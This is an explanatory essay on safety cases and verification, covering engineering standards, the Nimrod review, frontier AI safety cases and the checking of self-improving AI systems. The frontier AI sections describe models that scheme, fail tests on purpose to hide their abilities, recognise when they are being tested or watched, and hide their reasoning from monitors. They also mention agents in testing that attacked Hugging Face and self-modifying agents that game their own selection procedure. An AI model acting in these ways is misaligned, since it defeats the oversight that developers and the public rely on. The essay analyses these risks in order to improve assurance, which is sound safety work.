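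This standard depends on how well people search for doubts. In the braking case, people could record a decision about larger tyres only because someone had thought of them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) helps somewhat by classifying the defeaters in publicly available cases, but its classification has not yet been tested in user studies, and a list of past doubts may omit those that a new technology brings. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. The 62% for the braking system is therefore most useful for finding weak claims, not for deciding whether to sell the car.

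### How standards divide the work

Industry standards set some of the rules for when proof can replace other evidence. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-333 in 2011 as a supplement to DO-178C, the main guidance on software for civil aircraft. DO-333 lets a developer use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also justify each assumption and still test the software on the target computer.

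The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018), the main safety standard for electronics in cars, treats random hardware failures separately from systematic ones, such as design errors. For random failures at its most demanding level, it gives a target of less than 10 FIT for each safety goal, such as "the car brakes when it should". For systematic failures, it sets requirements for how engineers develop and check the system, and recommends formal verification as one of several methods.

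The 10 FIT target applies to dangerous failures of all the hardware behind a safety goal, so engineers can meet it by catching faults as well as preventing them. If the AI chip fails at 167 FIT and safety mechanisms catch 95% of its faults, about 8.4 FIT remain, which leaves only 1.6 FIT for the sensors, wiring and brakes. To show by life testing alone that the chip meets 10 FIT, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,850 chips for 1,000 hours without a failure, compared with 231 chips to show 167 FIT. The manufacturer would still need to know the activation energy.

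Neither a circuit proof nor a FIT figure shows that a neural network can recognise an obstacle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. It covers matters such as the data used for training and testing, and calls for an argument that the AI system is safe enough for its role. The developer has to decide what performance the network needs and justify that decision, and so must still judge whether the tests are realistic.

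### The Nimrod Review and the case against safety cases

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, drawn up in 2004 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

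Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. The assumption also misused a clean record, which is good evidence only while the aircraft stay in the same condition. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "ignoring of age issues" among the failings of military safety cases, along with great length, obscure language and too little involvement from the people who operated the aircraft. His review recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", a name that does not presuppose safety.

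His findings are strong evidence that a safety case can do harm when its authors already know what it has to conclude, but weaker evidence against the method, since he believed that a competent case would have prevented the accident. It is harder to show that safety cases generally work, and Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence that they are effective as a tool for regulators.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases, wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In a review of her paper, Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic Group disputed some readers' conclusion that this seriously undermined the use of safety cases offshore. A difference in accident rates alone cannot show whether safety cases work, because offshore drilling is dangerous and regulators may require safety cases where the danger is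 greatest. A fair test would compare similar operations with and without safety cases.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies developing the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, took up the idea early. *Safety cases at AISI* describes the institute's plan to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that such cases could also help companies meet the safety commitments many of them made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

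The AI Security Institute's *Safety Cases* page lists several publications that develop different main arguments:

| Date | Publication | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Template for a cyber inability argument | The model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks |
| January 2025 | Sketch of an AI control case | Outside controls would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it |
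| May 2025 | Sketch of an alignment case based on debate | Training the model through debates makes it behave honestly |
| June 2025 | Example of a case for safeguards | Safeguards make it hard enough for people to misuse the model |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is a reusable outline for a cyber safety case, which a developer has to fill in for a particular model. Inability arguments are the simplest kind of safety case argument, because a model that cannot do something dangerous needs no safeguard against doing it. They fail once a model gains the ability, and the developer then has to rely on controls, safeguards or evidence about the model's behaviour.

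Google DeepMind produced a case of this kind, arguing that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers followed Leveson's suggestion to try to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They found that the top claim was under-specified, that the case lacked adequate models of the AI system and its surroundings, and that its hazard analysis was limited. The case also covered only the product, not the organisation that made it.

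The reviewers' most serious objection is that the tests observe behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous internal capability. A model that can scheme might hide the ability by failing the tests on purpose. Poor results would then be likely whether the claim was true or false, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure would be close to zero. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which are stricter than a research exercise would need, but a company that wanted to rely on the case would have to meet them.

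*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to decisions about whether to deploy a model. It argues that decision-makers need to know the main sources of doubt as well as the level of confidence. In the DeepMind case, for example, the possibility that a model hides its abilities would matter more to them than an overall percentage.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear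 power.

The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* rely on measurement, monitoring and judgement. Developers should measure how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this would block a run. These measurements would help developers judge how far to trust a clean test record. Developers should also watch agents as they act, keep records of their actions that nobody can alter, and repeatedly attack their own containment systems to find gaps.

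Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The case and any incidents should also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. These rules give people a reason to look for defeaters, a reason the people who wrote the Nimrod case lacked. But the reviewers would all work for the company that wants to train the model, so they can't replace an independent countercase.

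By November, OpenAI had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among its new processes and describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, work that it describes as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

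- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

A model that could hide its reasoning and recognise when people were watching might both pass the tests and leave a clean record of internal use, so the two results would not be independent evidence of safety. The safety case therefore relies heavily on the claim about detection.

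In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they will not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions, but readers will not always be able to check the evidence.

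## Self-improving AI that changes its own hardware and software

A safety case covers one version of a system. An AI that keeps improving itself produces a new version with every change, so its engineers need evidence that a long series of changes is safe, not only the first change.

### A million changes in a row

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2005 comment on processor design, which MIRI's essay quotes, was about self-improving AI. He hoped that an AI would prove each change to its own code correct before making it. Ten thousand steps of proof would then be as reliable as ten, because in a consistent system "there are no independent sources of failure".

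Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this matters. A self-improving AI may have to make a million code changes, one after another, without a single catastrophe. If each change carries an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of getting through them all is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Reducing the total risk to 1% would require a risk of about one in 100 million per change. By the zero-failure bound, supporting that figure takes about 300 million trials without a failure for each change.

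Proofs avoid this accumulation because they can share premises. If an AI proves a million software changes correct using one specification and one machine model, and there is a 1% chance that either is wrong, the risk from those premises is 1% for the whole series. The risk would be the same for ten changes.

By contrast, each new transistor adds premises that rest on measurement, and any of them may be wrong. These risks add up as in the calculation above, even if all of the AI's deductions are correct.

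### Are chips almost perfectly deterministic?

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees about what an AI is trying to do rather than whether it will succeed. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue can show that it searches for winning positions, but not that it will beat Kasparov. They thought strong guarantees of this kind might be possible because code runs in "the almost perfectly deterministic environment of a computer chip", though they gave no error rates.

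Later evidence supports the premise of reliable hardware for single operations but not for long computations on many chips. In some tests, a faulty processor at Alibaba made one error every 100 minutes. If it performed 3 billion operations a second, that was one error in about 18 trillion operations, and most processors have no known fault. But 10,000 processors at that speed perform 18 trillion operations in 0.6 seconds. Google estimated that silent corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two.

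Proof checking is much easier to protect from hardware errors than training. A checker is a small program, and several machines can run it on the same proof. If a hardware error makes one machine accept an invalid proof once in a million times, two machines with independent faults both accept it once in a trillion times. Over a million changes, the total risk is then about one in a million. The faults are more likely to be independent if the two machines use different processor designs.

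The 2010 premise has two larger weaknesses. A chip may execute a neural network exactly as designed, but nobody has a precise specification of good motivations to check the network against. The premise also describes familiar chips, so the support for it no longer applies when an AI replaces them with a new kind.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving system that runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher looks for code that would rewrite the system's software, together with a proof that running this code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. The system changes itself only when it finds such a pair. It then runs the code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

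In the standard version, utility is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. If the machine keeps its current software, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting, which prevents the machine from accepting the first small gain it finds.

The searcher starts from several groups of axioms:

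| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory and registers |
| Reward | What each action costs, and which inputs count as reward |
| Environment | How the surroundings may respond, possibly only as a set of probability distributions |
| Initial software | The program the machine starts with |

Under one of Schmidhuber's hardware axioms, the instruction pointer, which is the number of the instruction the processor will run next, goes from n to n + 1 after a cycle unless a jump is due. The design assumes that the hardware behaves this way. If a defective counter sometimes skipped a number, the machine could derive a false conclusion about its own program without breaking any rule of inference.

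Schmidhuber sees no reason why the machine shouldn't improve its hardware too. In his example, a machine that will last 100 years proves that it will get more reward if it spends ten years building a faster computer. Suppose that reward is proportional to the amount of computation, and that the machine gets none while it builds. A computer k times as fast gives 90k units of reward instead of 100, so the project is worthwhile if k is more than about 1.11. Success doesn't have to be certain, because the theorem concerns expected reward. If k is 2 and a failed project leaves the machine with no reward at all, the project is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 100/180, or about 56%.

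The machine can easily make this deduction once it has k and the chance of success, which must come from the environment axioms or from measurements. The design allows for measurements because the machine can run experiments and use its inputs in proofs. It could therefore prove that building the computer is a good bet, given its test results and prior assumptions. Even if that proof is valid, the transistors could turn out to be slow.

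Schmidhuber also considers hardware that makes random errors. He writes that no theorem is certain on such hardware, and that formal statements hold with some probability at best. He thinks this may be the most realistic version of the machine, because all physical hardware is error-prone. Hardware errors also qualify Yudkowsky's argument. If hardware corrupts each inference with an independent probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a proof of ten steps goes wrong with probability 10⁻¹⁴ and a proof of ten thousand with probability 10⁻¹¹. The longer proof is less reliable, but both risks are tiny, and a second check on another machine reduces them further.

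He calls the extension to such hardware straightforward. The mathematics may be straightforward, but the error rates would become axioms, and they can only be found by measurement. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent, because a defective chip may repeat the same error whenever it processes the same data.

A machine that reasons in a formal system faces a separate problem when it builds its successor, and because the problem comes from logic, it would exist even on a perfect chip. Löb's theorem states that if a system containing ordinary arithmetic proves "if this system proves P, then P is true", it also proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because it would then also prove statements such as 0 = 1. According to *tiling agents*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, an agent could trust its successors if it could prove that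 whatever they conclude will be true, and its inability to do so is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the obstacle in 2013, and *seeking collaborators*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, describes a continuing project to study which properties survive self-modification.

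### Benchmarks in place of proof

A Gödel machine with limited resources must skip any improvement that it cannot prove useful in the time available. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, giving a coding program an extra tool may confuse the language model that has to use it, even though the tool might seem certain to help.

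They replaced proof with tests. Their system improves coding agents, each of which consists of a fixed language model and a Python program that gives it tools and instructions. It starts with one agent and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
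3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, a larger set. On SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, only the best agents go on to 200 tasks.
4. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that was not used in the search. With that model, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5%. The scores are dated, but this comparison is good evidence that the changes were real improvements.

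The tests are noisy, however. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38%, more than seven points above its score on the full set. With 50 tasks, the standard error for a true score of 31% is about 6.5 points, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. A self-improving system will usually overestimate its progress if it measures it with the same tests it used for selection.

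The line of agents that led to the SWE-bench winner included two drops in score. Zhang and colleagues could tolerate bad changes because the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive preserved every earlier version that could still edit code. Schmidhuber's machine has only one life, which is part of the reason it needs a proof before it acts. Isolation and the ability to return to earlier versions provide much of the protection that proof provides in his design.

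A coding score also provides little evidence about rare harms. If an agent completed 200 tasks without doing anything harmful, the zero-failure bound would support only the claim that its rate of harmful behaviour is below 1.5% per task. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that changes chosen only for their benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities. Their experiments did not change the language model, the hardware or the procedure for choosing agents.

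Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Fixed outside tests are more important for such agents, because an agent that can edit its own selection procedure might also make that procedure easier to pass.

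### AlphaEvolve: what to check and what to measure

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it rewrote software that runs on Google's own AI chips and computes on encrypted data. This cut the time for one operation from 9.4 to 3.5 milliseconds and for another from 4.85 to 3.71 milliseconds.

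Each of these results depends on two claims. The first, that the new program gives the right answers, is a logical claim, but the researchers tested it instead of proving it. For one encryption scheme, they used random inputs and every value of some small lookup tables, and for the other, a hidden set of known answers. The second claim, that the program is faster, is empirical, and they measured the speed on the chips.

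*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a stricter check. The exponent ω describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n matrices must grow with n. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for upper bounds on ω in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A separate program then converted the solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly and rounded each logarithm in the safe direction. The bound's validity therefore doesn't depend on how the search found the solution or on its rounding errors. However, the bound is a theorem about very large matrices and doesn't make any existing computer faster.

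Engineers can treat an AI's circuit designs in the same way. If an AI proposes a smaller circuit, such as the five-gate adder, equivalence checking can determine whether it computes the same function as the old one, however the AI arrived at its design. Proof best suits this kind of hardware improvement, but engineers still need to measure delays to show that the new circuit is faster.

### A risk budget for a long series of changes

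For changes that need measurement, engineers can limit the total risk by giving each change a share of a fixed budget. If the series has no planned end, the shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. One choice is to allow change n a risk of 0.006/n². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total is

0.006 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0099

which is just under 1%. By the zero-failure bound, supporting a risk of 0.006/n² takes 3n²/0.006, or 500n², clean trials.

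| Change | Allowed risk | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.006 | 500 |
| 10th | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 |
| 100th | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million |
| 1,000th | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 million |

A trial here has to cover the whole period the budget covers. Suppose the 1,000th change is a new transistor and the engineers count any chip failure within five years. With the acceleration factor of 78 from the earlier life test, each trial requires one chip to spend about 23 days in an oven, and the engineers need 500 million chips.

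Even this is too optimistic, because each bound has only 95% confidence and the engineers rely on a thousand of them. They can also divide the 5% chance of error among the changes, so that if change n exceeds its risk limit, it has at most a 0.03/n² chance of passing its trials. The 1,000th change then needs about 2.9 billion clean trials.

The engineers can save most of this work by deciding in advance how many changes to allow. If they stop after 1,000 and divide the 1% risk budget equally, each change may carry a risk of 10⁻⁵ and needs 300,000 clean trials at 95% confidence. The whole series then needs 300 million trials, compared with about 167 billion for the first 1,000 changes under the open-ended budget. When the budget runs out, people have to decide whether to grant another.

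Proof helps even though it can't certify the transistors. Software changes proved from the same premises don't each need a new share of the budget, so engineers can save the budget for changes that only tests can support.

### Gates that judge by overlapping evidence

The preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies risk budgets of this kind for a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to its own parameters. Scrivens wants the chances of accepting an unsafe change, δₙ, to have a finite sum, while the chances of accepting a safe one add up without limit. If the second sum were finite too, the system would eventually stop changing.

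If the gate works by classifying changes from their features, and safe and unsafe changes overlap, the two aims conflict. Suppose that the gate gives each change a score, that the scores are normally distributed, and that safe changes score Δ standard deviations higher on average. A gate that accepts a share δ of unsafe changes then accepts a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

of safe ones, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z. With Δ = 1 and the budget of 0.006/n², the gate accepts 6.5% of safe changes at the first step, 0.22% at the tenth and about one in a million at the thousandth. Even if every proposal were safe, it would accept only about 0.2 changes on average in the system's whole existence.

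Scrivens proves that the same thing happens for a wide class of overlapping distributions whenever δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1. This theorem doesn't cover some budgets that shrink more slowly, but a second theorem, about finite series, does. A classifier that is allowed to accept one unsafe change on average over a million steps can accept at most about 87 safe ones. If the limit is 0.01 unsafe changes, the same formula gives about two safe ones.

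The result assumes that the evidence stays equally informative from one change to the next, so it doesn't apply if an engineer runs more trials for each later change, as in the risk budget above. If the scores overlap only because of independent measurement noise, averaging 100 readings raises the separation from 1 to 10 standard deviations, and the gate can accept more than 99.99% of safe changes even at step 1,000. But if they overlap because the tests measure the wrong thing, repeating the tests doesn't help.

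Scrivens's solution is to verify changes instead of classifying them. Suppose a robot's current controller keeps it at least 2 m from every obstacle, and its path moves by at most 10 m per unit of change in the controller's parameters. Any change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2 units is then safe. Scrivens tested a gate of this kind on GPT-2, an early language model, with 147,456 adjustable numbers. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that an estimated limit on the model's sensitivity was correct. Without that assumption, the guarantee covered only 17,408 numbers.

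This solution does not work for a new transistor, because the chance of accepting an unsafe change is zero only if the premises are certain. In addition, every accepted safe change counts as useful in the theorems, so a system that shuffled its parameters forever without improving would satisfy both of Scrivens's aims.

### Improvements that no gate can recognise

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate can accept every genuine improvement to an AI agent and nothing else. The paper treats an agent as a program and, in the simplest case, scores it 1 if it outputs 1 on a given input and 0 otherwise. If such a gate existed and the current agent scored 0, someone could write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepted the candidate, the candidate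 would score 0, which is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejected it, the candidate would score 1, and the gate would have missed an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. They extend it to gates that make random choices and to programs that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals. The argument works only if programs may run for any length of time. It fails if the gate gives every candidate a time limit, because a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself cannot finish in time.

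The theorem only slightly weakens the case for proof. It rules out a gate that never accepts a bad change and never rejects a good one, but a gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs can still avoid accepting bad ones. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. The AI therefore loses some progress, but Yudkowsky's argument for proof does not require it to find every improvement.

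In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) models self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next, and shows that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

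A system can keep a proved property even as it changes. For example, a software agent might be free to rewrite everything except a small verified monitor that limits its spending to £100. The limit would hold however the agent's behaviour changed, as long as the hardware worked and the agent could not bypass the monitor. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorem does not rule them out, and engineers may be glad to accept them.

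Neither preprint's undecidability results apply to physical improvements. Moser and colleagues' basic score depends only on the function a program computes, so switching to a chip that is twice as fast doesn't change it. Their time limit counts program steps, not seconds. Gumbau Mezquita uses "finite hardware configurations" to mean finite logical structures, not physical chips, and he accepts that an algorithm can in principle check any one of them.

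Another result from Moser and colleagues has a closer parallel in hardware. They describe a series of updates to a program that can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. After five updates, the number of tasks it solves within the time limit rises from 0 to 5, while the number it can solve given enough time falls from 10 to 5. The gate approves every update without anyone trying to deceive it.

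A life test can miss a decline in the same way. Suppose an AI proposes a series of faster transistors, and the test represents nine years of use. If the first design lasts 20 years and the next three last 17, 14 and 11, all four pass, although the last design lasts little more than half as long as the first. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. For transistors, engineers could leave some chips of each design in the oven long after approving it, and keep the old machines until the longer test is over.
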